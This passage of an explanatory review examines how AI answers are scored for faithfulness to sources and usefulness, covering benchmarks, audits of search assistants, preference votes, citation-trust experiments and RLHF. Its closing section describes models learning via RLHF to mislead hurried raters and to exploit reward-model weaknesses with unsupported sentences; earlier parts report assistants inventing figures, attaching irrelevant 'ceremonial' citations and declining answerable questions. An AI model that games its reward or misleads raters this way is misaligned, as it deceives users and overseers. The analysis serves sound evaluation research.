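Models sometimes answered correctly without the deciding fact, so they must have drawn on memory or occasionally guessed well. Within most model families, larger models did this more often. A user who wants the right answer from any source would welcome these answers, but an auditor would count them all as errors. Some of the benchmark's passages are altered to contradict real-world facts, so it can also separate memory from reading. Qwen3.5-9B's strict score was 80% on the true versions of these passages and 48% on the altered ones.

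Zhang and colleagues suggest that models over-answer because their training rewards correct answers and treats suitable refusals as mistakes. A benchmark that scores only accuracy creates the same incentive. They tested no closed commercial models, so it is unclear how much the most widely used products over-answer.

### Ways of combining the scores

A gate, like the one in FACTS Grounding, passes an answer only if it meets both requirements. Excellent grounding cannot make up for a useless reply, and the invented headphones answer fails however pleasing it is. A gate also ignores differences of degree. An answer that barely addresses the request counts the same as a thorough one, and a long report with one doubtful sentence counts the same as one that is wrong throughout.

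An average allows one quality to compensate for the other. If we score each headphones answer 0 or 1 for faithfulness and for how helpful it appears, the copied answer gets 1 and 0, the invented one gets 0 and 1, and both average 0.5. Few shop owners would consider them equally good, since the invented answer promises customers a refund that the shop doesn't offer.

A product is the result of multiplying the two scores, which gives zero to both of those answers. For whole systems, it favours balance. Three of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested have almost the same average, but for different reasons:

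| Model | Correct when the fact is present | Declines when it is missing | Average | Product | Strict paired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 37.9% | 87.8% | 62.8% | 33.2% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning | 81.4% | 43.4% | 62.4% | 35.4% | 33.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 57.5% | 64.8% | 61.2% | 37.3% | 36.3% |

Olmo declines too often, Qwen answers too often, and Phi makes both errors at a moderate rate. Olmo ranks first and Phi last on the average, but the product and the strict score reverse the order. Shin and colleagues combine an answering score with a refusal score using the harmonic mean, which also penalises imbalance between the two.

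The product of a model's accuracies on the two kinds of passage is within three points of its strict score for all 39 models. Knowing whether a model answers a question correctly when the passage contains the fact therefore barely helps predict whether it will decline the same question when the fact is missing. A team that has both accuracies could use their product to estimate the strict score.

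This shortcut doesn't work everywhere. Another of the 2025 FACTS tests, about images, requires an answer to include the essential facts and contradict nothing known to be true. Gemini 3 Pro met the first requirement 68% of the time and the second 57%. If the two were unrelated, about 39% of its answers would meet both, but 46% did. Complete answers were therefore more likely to be free of contradictions, perhaps because some images are easier than others. Completeness and accuracy didn't conflict from one answer to the next, but they did to some extent between models. GPT-5 contradicted the facts less often than Gemini 3 Pro but left out essential facts more often.

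Separate rates for faithfulness and usefulness can therefore leave it unclear how many answers are both. If 60% of a system's answers are faithful and 60% are useful, the share that are both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Finding the actual figure requires scoring the same answers for both properties.

Plotting a frontier avoids having to choose a formula for combining support and usefulness. Each system appears as a point, or as a curve if its threshold can be adjusted, with support on one axis and usefulness on the other. One system is clearly better than another if it scores higher on both. Filice and colleagues prove a version of this for their measures of precision and recall. If one method scores higher on both than another, a product built on it will serve users better, whether the product replaces a rejected answer with "I don't know", an answer from memory or a call to a larger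 model. The proof assumes that the quality of this fallback doesn't depend on which answers the method rejects. That isn't strictly true in practice, but in their experiments the better methods still generally led to better products.

When two curves cross, neither system is better for every purpose. Researchers often summarise each curve by the area under it, but this gives equal weight to all levels of coverage, including those that no product would use. A shop that needs to answer at least 80% of its customers' questions should compare systems only at 80% coverage and above. A hospital that can pass difficult questions to a pharmacist may care more about lower coverage, where the system answers half the questions and is almost never wrong.

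## Audits of deployed search assistants

Benchmarks like FACTS Grounding supply the documents, so they don't show how well a commercial product finds and cites documents on its own. In an audit, researchers send questions to a working product and check its answers against the pages it cites. They normally see the answer and its links but not the text the model received.

### Four assistants in 2023

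Between late February and late March 2023, Liu and colleagues sent 1,450 questions to each of four search assistants: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. The questions came from 12 sets, including old Google searches, debate topics and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. For one set, the researchers sent Reddit questions as soon as users posted them, so that no assistant could copy the replies. NeevaAI declined 22.7% of the questions, and the other three answered almost all of them.

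Thirty-four crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test judged the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the statements that needed support (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the statement they were attached to (citation precision). Before seeing the citations, the crowdworkers rated the answers' perceived helpfulness at an average of 4.50 out of 5.

| Product | Citation precision | Citation recall | Perceived helpfulness (1 to 5) | Similarity to cited text |
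|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 | 28.6 |

Citation precision and perceived helpfulness had a correlation of −0.96 across the four products. Bing Chat had the most precise citations and the lowest helpfulness rating, while YouChat had the least precise citations and the highest rating.

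Liu and colleagues think the cause is copying. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for shared sequences of words, to measure how closely each supported or partly supported statement matched the wording of its source passage. Bing Chat's answers were the closest to their sources. As with the copied answer about the headphones, copying keeps citations precise but can make an answer irrelevant. When asked an All Souls question about whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements from search results that were mostly about biological evolution.

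### Testing the correlation

The correlation of −0.96 is calculated from only four averages, one per product. Each average is reliable because it covers more than 1,100 answers, but four products are too few to estimate a correlation reliably. If the two measures were unrelated and normally distributed, four products would still show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 4% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it can't be dismissed, especially when researchers have several measures to compare.

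The correlation between citation precision and perceived helpfulness stays negative whichever product is left out, ranging from −0.78 to −0.99. The correlation between recall and perceived helpfulness is −0.53 across all four products, but +0.96 without YouChat, which left most of its statements uncited. Recall is closer to what a reader needs from citations, because precision ignores uncited statements. An answer with one good citation and nine uncited sentences would have perfect precision.

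The explanation that copying raises citation precision depends heavily on Bing Chat. The correlation between similarity to the cited text and citation precision is 0.80 across all four products, but about −0.41 without Bing Chat. Perplexity.ai copied the least but had the second-highest precision.

Averaging the same data by type of question, instead of by product, reverses the main result. Across the 12 sets of questions, precision and perceived helpfulness correlate at about +0.74. Google searches with a short answer in a Wikipedia paragraph scored 81.5% for precision and 4.62 for helpfulness, while the All Souls questions scored 67.8% and 4.38. Easy questions get answers that are better cited and seem more helpful, so one quality does not always come at the expense of the other.

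One pattern does favour the copying explanation. If copying makes answers less useful, the effect should be largest when no web page contains a ready-made answer. Raters scored Bing Chat 0.34 to 0.41 points below YouChat on the essay, debate and Reddit questions, but only about 0.21 points below it on average on the Google searches. A difference in tone or length could produce the same pattern, so copying is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for Bing Chat's low ratings.

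The most secure finding is that raters who couldn't see the citations didn't seem to miss them. They gave their highest ratings to a product whose citations fully supported only one statement in nine. A developer who relied on such ratings would have had no reason to improve its citations.

### Google's AI Overviews

The 2023 products have since changed a great deal, and far more people now see AI Overviews, the generated answers that Google places above its search results. The AI company Oumi tested these answers at the request of The New York Times in October 2025, and again in February 2026 after Google had upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), the Miami Herald's republication of the Times article, reports on 4,326 searches in each round, with questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of hard factual questions with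 short answers.

Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but over the same period the share of correct answers that their linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% of the total (0.85 × 0.63) to about 40% (0.91 × 0.44).

Oumi's own account differs slightly. A chart in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) gives the 37% and 56% as shares of all overviews, including incorrect ones, so the share that were correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The drop is about 14 points under both accounts, but it comes from only 158 questions, those for which Oumi could get an overview and readable citations in both rounds. The margin of error is about 11 points if we treat the two rounds as independent samples. In a larger set of 1,609 Gemini 3 overviews, a similar 39% were correct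 and fully supported, but there was no matching set for Gemini 2.

To check support, Oumi's software took a screenshot of each overview, converted it to text and downloaded the passages the citations pointed to. HallOumi++, a checker Oumi built, then compared each claim with those passages. An overview counted as fully supported only if every claim in it passed. In the larger set, 67% of claims passed, but overviews averaged three claims each, so more than half of the overviews had at least one claim that failed.

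This all-or-nothing rule also makes the drop harder to interpret. Suppose each claim has a 72% chance of being supported, whichever model writes it. An overview with two claims would then be fully supported 52% of the time, and one with three claims 37%. If Gemini 3 wrote longer overviews, that alone could explain the drop, but Webb doesn't report the number of claims per overview for Gemini 2. Longer overviews would still give users more unsupported claims, even if each claim were as likely to be supported as before.

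The rule about passages probably makes the overviews look worse than they are. Most of Google's citations link to a fragment of a page, and Oumi checked only the fragments. A claim supported two paragraphs further down would count as unsupported, even though a reader could find the evidence. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have used other text from the same pages, or from pages that Google didn't list.

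A Google spokesperson objected to the study, telling the newspaper that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. In a statement quoted in The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), the company also criticised the use of one AI system to grade another. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that SimpleQA's designers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so everyday searches should produce fewer errors. It also notes that Oumi didn't test whether people would have done better with ordinary search results.

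Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three points of each other on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version of it. A person reviewed the checker's verdicts on 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. But 25 overviews contain only about 75 claims, and even finding no errors in 50 of them would be consistent with an error rate of nearly 6%. The objections about SimpleQA matter more for the 91% figure than for the fall in support, since Oumi asked the same questions in both rounds. However, the checker's error rate could still have differed between the two models.

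Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells tools for building custom AI models. Webb's article presents HallOumi as an example of what customers could build and offers them free credits. Oumi hasn't released HallOumi++, so other researchers can't rerun the check. These are reasons to want a second audit, though they don't make the figures wrong.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) covers 55,393 trending searches from March and April 2026 and reports that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of 98,020 claims. Oumi's figure was much higher, at 33%. Trending searches are probably easier to find sources for than SimpleQA's obscure facts, and the two teams checked support differently. Anyone quoting an error rate for AI Overviews should therefore also give the type of question and the method of checking.

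Oumi found that accuracy rose while faithfulness fell, but accuracy is only one part of helpfulness. Oumi counted an overview as accurate if it contained the right answer to the question, whatever else it contained. It did not measure whether the overview was clear, complete, or relevant to someone who wanted more than a date or a name.

The newspaper's examples also show that inaccurate answers can relate to their sources in different ways. One overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the organisation's own site, which lists him, so the answer was both false and unfaithful. Another gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, although it opened in 1986. One of its three links was to a Wikipedia page that gave both years, so following that source more closely wouldn't have shown which year was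 right.

### News answers judged by journalists

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint project of the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, used journalists instead of a checker to rate answers. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. Among other things, they judged whether the sources an assistant provided supported its claims and whether an answer gave a non-expert enough context to understand the subject. This is one of the few audits to cover both support and part of helpfulness.

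The EBU found a significant sourcing problem in 31% of answers. This figure includes answers with no links at all, so it isn't a rate of unsupported claims. Gemini accounts for much of it, since 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page. Without Gemini, the figure is 18%. Among the Gemini answers that did link to a specific page, about half still had a significant sourcing problem.

| Assistant | Significant sourcing problem | Significant inaccuracy, apart from misquotation | Significant lack of context |
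|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 16% | 10% |

These results don't show a consistent conflict between support and usefulness. Perplexity was among the best on both sourcing and context. Copilot matched it on sourcing but left readers without enough context more often than any other assistant. Gemini had by far the worst sourcing but the fewest significant inaccuracies.

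The journalists' comments describe failures that a single score would hide. ChatGPT answered a question about China's exports with many figures that appeared in neither of its two sources. Perplexity listed nine articles under an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico but referred to only three, and the others included reports on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations" because they give an impression of research without supporting the answer. When Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

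The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), counting both the main questions and some local ones that broadcasters added. The rate was 3% in an earlier BBC study, which used different questions. The drop may not be an improvement, since some of the subjects were uncertain or still changing. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini offered an explanation when the accurate reply was that nobody knew.

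The study's design probably affected some of these results. Each prompt included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the EBU suggests that this may be why Gemini so often credited a broadcaster without linking to it. Journalists noted such false or uncheckable credits in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. Ordinary users rarely name a preferred source, so Gemini's rate in normal use could be lower. The broadcasters also had a stake in the outcome, because they were judging how other companies' products treated their work, and the report calls for publishers to have more control over how their work is used. Project teams rechecked every problem that journalists had rated as significant, which would have removed some false alarms but wouldn't have found problems the journalists missed.

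### Ten models and 761,495 citations

The largest of these audits, *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), compares ten models that can search the web, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. The researchers sent each model 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask specialists about subjects such as medicine, law and programming. They used the companies' developer interfaces, so the answers may differ from those in the consumer apps. They then downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o-mini rate how faithfully each citing sentence reflected its source, on a five-point scale.

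The judge gave one of the two lowest scores to 30.6% of the citations, and most of these were for claims it couldn't find in the source at all. The rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model. The judge agreed well with people on a sample of 200 (kappa was at least 0.79 on every rating task). But Seo, Jeong and colleagues could download pages for only 63% of the citations. Forums and blogs often blocked their software, so these rates leave out many less formal sources.

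Low error rates per citation add up over a long answer. Claude Sonnet misrepresented its source in 13.1% of citations, but it gave nearly 13 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one misrepresentation. If the errors had been spread at random, about 83% of answers would have contained one, so the errors tended to cluster in the same answers.

The audit also reports a trade-off between faithfulness and the suitability of sources, rather than between faithfulness and helpfulness. Seo, Jeong and colleagues rated whether each type of source suited the subject. A personal blog is acceptable for a cooking question, for example, but not for a medical one. Claude Haiku was the most faithful model, but 30.1% of its citations were to unsuitable types of source. Only 8.0% of the sources GPT-5 cited were unsuitable, but it misrepresented 42.3% of its sources. No model did well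 on both measures. A faithful summary of a marketing blog may help someone with a medical question no more than a careless summary of a government page would.

The evidence for this trade-off has a weakness like that of the 2023 correlation. Models from the same company behaved much alike, so the ten models are closer to five independent cases. Differences between companies accounted for 88% of the variation in faithfulness and 96% of the variation in suitability. The pattern also appears weakly across individual citations. Calculating from the published shares, we find that models misrepresented about 33% of the suitable sources they cited and 24% of the unsuitable ones, but this gap could exist only because the more faithful models cited more blogs.

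Readers are unlikely to notice any of this from the answers alone. All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it faithfully every time. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and the judge marked 80% to 100% of those citations as unfaithful.

### Why the citations fail

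Audits are good at measuring how often citations fail, but they can rarely identify the cause. Suppose a shop's assistant reads the returns policy and a help page, then tells a customer that exchanges require a receipt. The rule comes from the help page, but the assistant links only to the policy. An auditor who opens the link will record an unsupported claim, although the model repeated a real source correctly. The auditor would record the same thing if the model had invented the rule, or if the shop had removed it from the policy after the assistant answered. A wrong link calls for better placement of citations and an invented rule calls for a more faithful model, while a later change to the policy isn't the assistant's fault.

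Seo, Jeong and colleagues suspect that companies' search systems explain most of the differences they found, because larger models from the same company cited sources about as well as smaller ones. One of their comparisons suggests that the model matters too. Perplexity's reasoning model misrepresented 18.0% of its sources, compared with 34.1% for its standard model, while the share of unsuitable sources was nearly the same. But the reasoning model gave half as many citations, so it may have been more careful with each source or may have cited sources only for the easier claims.

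To separate these causes, researchers would have to give different models the same retrieved pages, or give one model pages from different search systems. As Seo, Jeong and colleagues acknowledge, outsiders can't do this with closed commercial products. The 2023 correlation has the same limitation. Because Bing Chat and YouChat differed in far more than how much they copied, it can't show whether Bing Chat would have seemed more helpful if it had copied less.

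## What users and experts prefer when they vote

Pairwise votes can help show whether users mind when a product's citations are poor, which an audit of the citations can't. With enough votes, researchers can identify features that winning answers tend to share, such as length or a large number of citations, and test whether answers win more often when their citations support them.

### From votes to coefficients

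The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each system a single score and assumes that only the gap between two scores matters. If system A has score a and system B has score b, then

P(A wins) = exp(a) ÷ [exp(a) + exp(b)]

A's odds of winning are its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. Under this formula, the odds equal exp(a − b), so their logarithm is a − b. Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

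Scores show which system people prefer but not why. To study the reasons, researchers add differences between the two answers to the equation:

log odds that A wins = (a − b) + β₁ × (extra length of A's answer) + β₂ × (extra citations in A's answer)

Each β is a coefficient. If β₂ is positive, answers with more citations win more often than the two systems' scores would predict.

Researchers first put all the differences on a common scale, where one unit is usually a standard deviation, roughly the typical gap between two answers. If β₂ is 0.209, one extra unit of citations multiplies A's odds of winning by exp(0.209), or 1.23. If the systems are otherwise evenly matched, A's odds rise from 1 to 1.23 and its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 55%. If A would already win 80% of the time, its odds rise from 4 to 4.93, but its chance of winning rises only to 83%.

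### What Search Arena's users chose

The value of 0.209 comes from a public website where anyone could ask a question and vote between two anonymous systems with web search. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes collected there between March and May 2025. Users came from 136 countries and asked for a simple fact in only about a fifth of their prompts. In most of the others, they wanted analysis, recommendations, explanations or help with a task.

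| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Chance of winning, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.334 | 1.40 | 58% |
| Longer, simple factual questions only | 0.156 | 1.17 | 54% |
| More cited sources | 0.209 | 1.23 | 55% |
| More supporting citations | 0.285 | 1.33 | 57% |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 1.31 | 57% |

Length had less than half as much effect for simple factual questions, which suggests that users weren't just voting for longer answers. Citations had the largest effect for requests for analysis and no significant effect for practical guidance, such as how to fix a piece of software.

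Answers that cited technical sites, blogs or social media also did slightly better than average with users, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for a request about current events. One user who asked for sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages to one based on Wikipedia.

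The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to faithfulness. Miroyan and colleagues took about 100 conversations from each of eight types of request and downloaded more than 20,000 cited pages. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and decide whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. They then added the number of citations of each kind to the Bradley-Terry model. Supporting and irrelevant citations predicted a win almost equally well, and contradicting citations had no significant effect.

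This result is weaker than it looks, because it rests on about 800 conversations and one automatic checker. If each conversation supplied one vote, the margin of error on each coefficient would be at least 0.14, so users could value supporting citations noticeably more or less than irrelevant ones. Equal coefficients also may not mean that users value each citation equally, because a typical gap in supporting citations could be several times larger than a typical gap in irrelevant ones. Answers that make more claims also have room for more citations of both kinds, so users may have liked fuller answers rather than the citations themselves.

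The checker's "irrelevant" label also covered some near misses, including claims that the model had inferred from a page but that differed slightly from its content. A user could easily miss such an error even after opening the link, whereas a link to a page on another subject would be obvious. The analysis shows that winning votes in this setting is poor evidence of accurate citations. It is correlational, though, as Miroyan and colleagues stress, so it can't show that adding an irrelevant citation would win votes.

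### What researchers chose

People who know a subject might vote differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, August 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a site where 102 researchers chose between cited answers to scientific questions. Its statistical model extends Bradley-Terry to allow for differences between subjects, types of question and pairs of systems. It also controls for the answers' length and how much of each answer's content was missing from the other.

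Hou and colleagues measured the diversity of an answer's citations separately from their number. They used Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the citations that go to each source. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. Citing each of those papers three times raises the number of citations from 4 to 12 but leaves the diversity at 2. An answer that cites only one paper has a diversity of 0, however many times it cites it.

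The table shows how an answer's chance of winning changed, in percentage points, when it exceeded its rival by one more standard deviation on each feature. Figures in brackets are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Who chose | More diverse citations | More citations | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | (−1.2) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | (+1.4) | +11.1 |
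| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | (−0.4) | +9.4 |
| Skywork Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | (0.0) |

The researchers preferred fewer but more diverse citations. Their preference for diversity was small and uncertain, with a margin of error that nearly included zero. The four model judges, which judged the same answers without access to the cited papers, all favoured diversity more strongly than the researchers did. Three of them also strongly favoured longer answers. Skywork, the only one trained specifically to judge answers, did not, and it penalised extra citations more than three times as heavily as the researchers did.

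A second dataset, ResearchQA, gave similar results for citations, but it has only 169 usable comparisons, all between the same two systems. Its 31 annotators, who had PhDs or were studying for them, also strongly preferred longer answers (+21.4 points), so expertise doesn't reliably remove the preference for length. The annotators penalised answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list (−10.1 points). The model judges showed no significant penalty for this, although a reader can spot the mismatch without opening a source.

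Hou and colleagues then altered the reference list under one answer in each pair without changing the answer itself. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles reduced the judges' preference for that answer by about 6 to 20 points. Swapping the web addresses so that the links led to the wrong papers reduced it by only 2 to 4 points, and the change was significant for just two of the four judges. The judges couldn't follow the links, so they reacted mainly to how the references looked.

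### Why the two studies differ

Search Arena's users favoured answers with more citations and the researchers favoured answers with fewer, but the studies counted different things. Miroyan and colleagues counted cited sources, while Hou and colleagues counted every citation and held diversity constant, so the −3.5 mostly describes answers that cite the same papers repeatedly. Citing a new paper usually raises both the count and the diversity, and the two effects partly cancel out. If Hou and colleagues had left out diversity, they would probably have found a weaker penalty for extra citations.

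The systems on Search Arena also did their own searching, whereas both answers in a SciArena pair drew on the same retrieved papers. One of Perplexity's systems won 63.9% of its contests on Search Arena when it could read more web text and 57.6% when it read less. The version that read more also cited more sources and wrote longer answers. Voters may have preferred it for its better research, which also produced the extra citations. Unless the analysis holds length constant, a coefficient for citations will also include part of the preference for longer answers.

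Expertise probably also affects how people judge citations. A long string of references makes a sentence harder to read and adds little for a specialist who already knows the main papers, though a newcomer may take it as a sign of thoroughness. The researchers in both of Hou and colleagues' datasets also had access to the cited papers, though they may not have read them. Hou and colleagues warn that even experts sometimes use shortcuts to judge citations.

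The SciArena study did not measure whether the cited papers supported the answers' claims, so it can't show whether experts reward accurate citations. So far, the experts' preference for fewer citations shows only that they dislike clutter. Comparing them directly with Search Arena's users would require running the same support check on SciArena's answers.

### Where people want a citation

Readers want citations more for some statements than for others, a difference that counting citations doesn't measure. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (February 2026), Ando and Harada showed 402 people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which sentence in each pair should have a citation. Wikipedia's editors had already flagged each sentence for a problem, such as vague wording, jargon or an unsourced medical claim.

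Across 2,596 pairs, people chose medical claims most often. They preferred them to every other category, from 57% of the time against jargon to 76% of the time against vague sentences. They also chose sentences containing numbers 61.9% of the time. Most of these choices make sense if readers want to be able to check the statements that would do the most harm if wrong. For the customer with the opened headphones, a citation for the exchange rule would be more useful than one for a general remark about the shop.

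Eleven language models judged the same pairs, and the best of them agreed with people only 62.7% of the time. Ten of the eleven chose sentences that Wikipedia's editors had marked "citation needed" more often than people did, probably because that label was so common in their training data. All eleven chose sentences with numbers less often than people did, although GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 came close. Only one person judged each pair, so the study didn't measure how often two people would agree. If people often disagree with one another, 62.7% may be near the best that any model could achieve.

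### Experiments that vary the citations

In the voting studies, the two answers differed in many ways at once, so researchers have to assign citations at random to measure their effect alone. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask GPT-4 any ten questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some people got relevant web pages as citations, and others got random pages from earlier participants' questions.

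Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. One citation accounted for most of the gain, and the difference between one and five was not significant. This is some evidence that people respond more to the presence of citations than to how many there are.

The effect of random citations is less clear. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, the researchers found that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. Trust was therefore about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none. The paper says that even random citations increased trust, but it reports no separate test of that difference. Judging by the group sizes, the margin of error is at least 0.2 points, so the true effect could be zero.

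The gap of 0.27 points is also odd because participants usually had no way to tell a random citation from a relevant one. Both kinds appeared as plain numbers, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over one, which they did for 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%). To produce this gap, random citations would have had to lower trust by nearly 3 points whenever someone checked. But the answers with random citations that people checked averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. Trust in later answers also did not fall after someone had checked a random citation. Much of the gap may therefore be a chance difference between the 87 people who got random citations and the 110 who got relevant ones.

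People who checked a citation reported less trust in the answer. Participants chose whether to check, so doubt may have led them to check, checking may have created doubt, or both.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 people in the United States. Participants read Google's AI-generated answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The wording was always the same, but only some participants saw the links. Links raised trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale, a real but very small effect. They raised willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121 points.

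For some questions, Li and Aral then replaced one link in an answer with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by 0.021 points, with a margin of error of about 0.03, so the difference was not significant. They conclude that invalid references increase trust as much as valid ones, but the evidence does not support so strong a claim, because the other links in each answer still worked. Irrelevant links also appeared in only two questions, and the margin of error for those was about 0.13 points, more than the whole benefit of having links. The experiment shows that one bad link among several good ones goes largely unnoticed, but it did not test whether people would trust an answer with only bad links as much.

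Another group saw the same answers without links but with coloured highlighting. Green marked statements for which Google had found similar content, and orange marked statements for which it had found conflicting content or none. Some answers showed both colours and others only orange. On average, highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points, more than links raised it. Answers with only orange marks were trusted 0.338 points less than answers with both colours. Readers were right to be more cautious about the orange statements, but a company that judged its product by users' trust would have a reason to remove the warnings.

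Readers also seldom check citations in commercial products. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that participants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction remained high even with Qwen, whose references were less accurate.

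### When a vote carries information about support

A vote records which answer one person preferred, given what that person could see. When three experts judged 100 of Search Arena's contests, they agreed with the original user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% by chance. But a voter who hasn't read the sources can only guess whether they support the answer, and confident wording makes a wrong guess more likely.

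The headphones example shows how much this matters. Suppose 70% of people who haven't read the shop's policy prefer the invented answer, which promises a refund, to the exchange answer. Suppose also that 95% of those who have read it prefer the exchange answer. If 10% of voters read the policy, the exchange answer gets

0.90 × 30% + 0.10 × 95% = 36.5%

of the votes and loses. It wins only if more than about 31% of voters read the policy. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because a larger sample only makes the shop more certain that customers prefer the invented answer.

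Votes can still indirectly reflect support when good sources improve an answer in ways that readers notice. Miroyan and colleagues tested this on a general chat site by comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, hiding the search version's citations. Over 544 contests the two versions did about equally well. On simple factual questions, however, users preferred the version with search, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Users couldn't see any citations, so they must have been responding to the answers themselves, perhaps because search made them more specific or up to date. They might have voted the same way for a false answer that was equally specific.

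Telling voters about an answer's sources or coverage can change their choices considerably. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) gave crowdworkers pairs of answers in which one was better by design. The weaker answer came from the model's memory or covered only part of the subject. The crowdworkers said which answer they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with accurate notes about each answer's sources or coverage. They favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 judgements without the notes and 165 of 300 with them.

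The notes made the task easy, since some included an explicit statement that an answer had no traceable source. Even so, the better answer won only 55% of the time. Some participants preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or more practical, and some said that sources didn't matter for questions of taste, such as which Marvel film is best. Those are reasonable grounds for a vote, but they are unrelated to whether sources support the answer. Only 21 people took part, six of them supplied 60% of the judgements, and no comparison group judged the pairs twice without notes.

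Writing accurate notes requires someone to check the answers first. Showing voters the relevant passages is simpler. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw retrieved passages judged whether an AI tool's answers were true about as well as people who had the full source, and the passages offered a good compromise between accuracy and speed. A voter who has read the passage may still choose the less faithful answer because it is clearer. Developers who want to know whether the source supports an answer therefore need to ask that separately, as Menick and colleagues did before asking their raters which answer they preferred.

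## Training experiments on approval and grounding

Votes are used to rank finished products, but developers also use them to train models by way of a reward model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If voters like a certain kind of unsupported sentence, training can make the model write it more often.

### What is wanted, what is approved and what is rewarded

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities. The first is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer, which careful experts with no time limit could judge. The second is what ordinary raters approve when they have only a few minutes. The third is the score from the reward model, which imitates those raters. Only this score directly shapes the answering model, because the other two are too expensive to collect for every answer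 produced in training.

A model can raise its score by exploiting a quirk of the reward model that people don't share. Wen and colleagues mention an earlier summariser that learned to maximise word overlap with reference summaries and became barely readable. Developers notice this kind of failure as soon as they read the output. They are less likely to notice when the model exploits a weakness that the reward model learned from its raters, because a developer who spot-checks answers in a hurry has the same weakness.

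In grounded question answering, a reward model that receives the question and the answer but not the source has to give an invented packaging rule the same score as a real one with the same wording.

### When an unsupported sentence pays

Suppose that adding an unsupported sentence to an answer raises approval by g. A rater notices the problem with probability d, and then takes off p. The average effect on approval is

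g − d × p

so training favours the sentence when g is greater than d × p.

In the earlier vote about the opened headphones, the answer with the invented refund led the exchange answer by 40 points among people who hadn't read the policy and trailed it by 90 among those who had. So g is 40, and noticing the invention reduces that lead by 130 points. If one voter in ten reads the policy, the invented answer still leads by 40 − 0.10 × 130 = 27 points.

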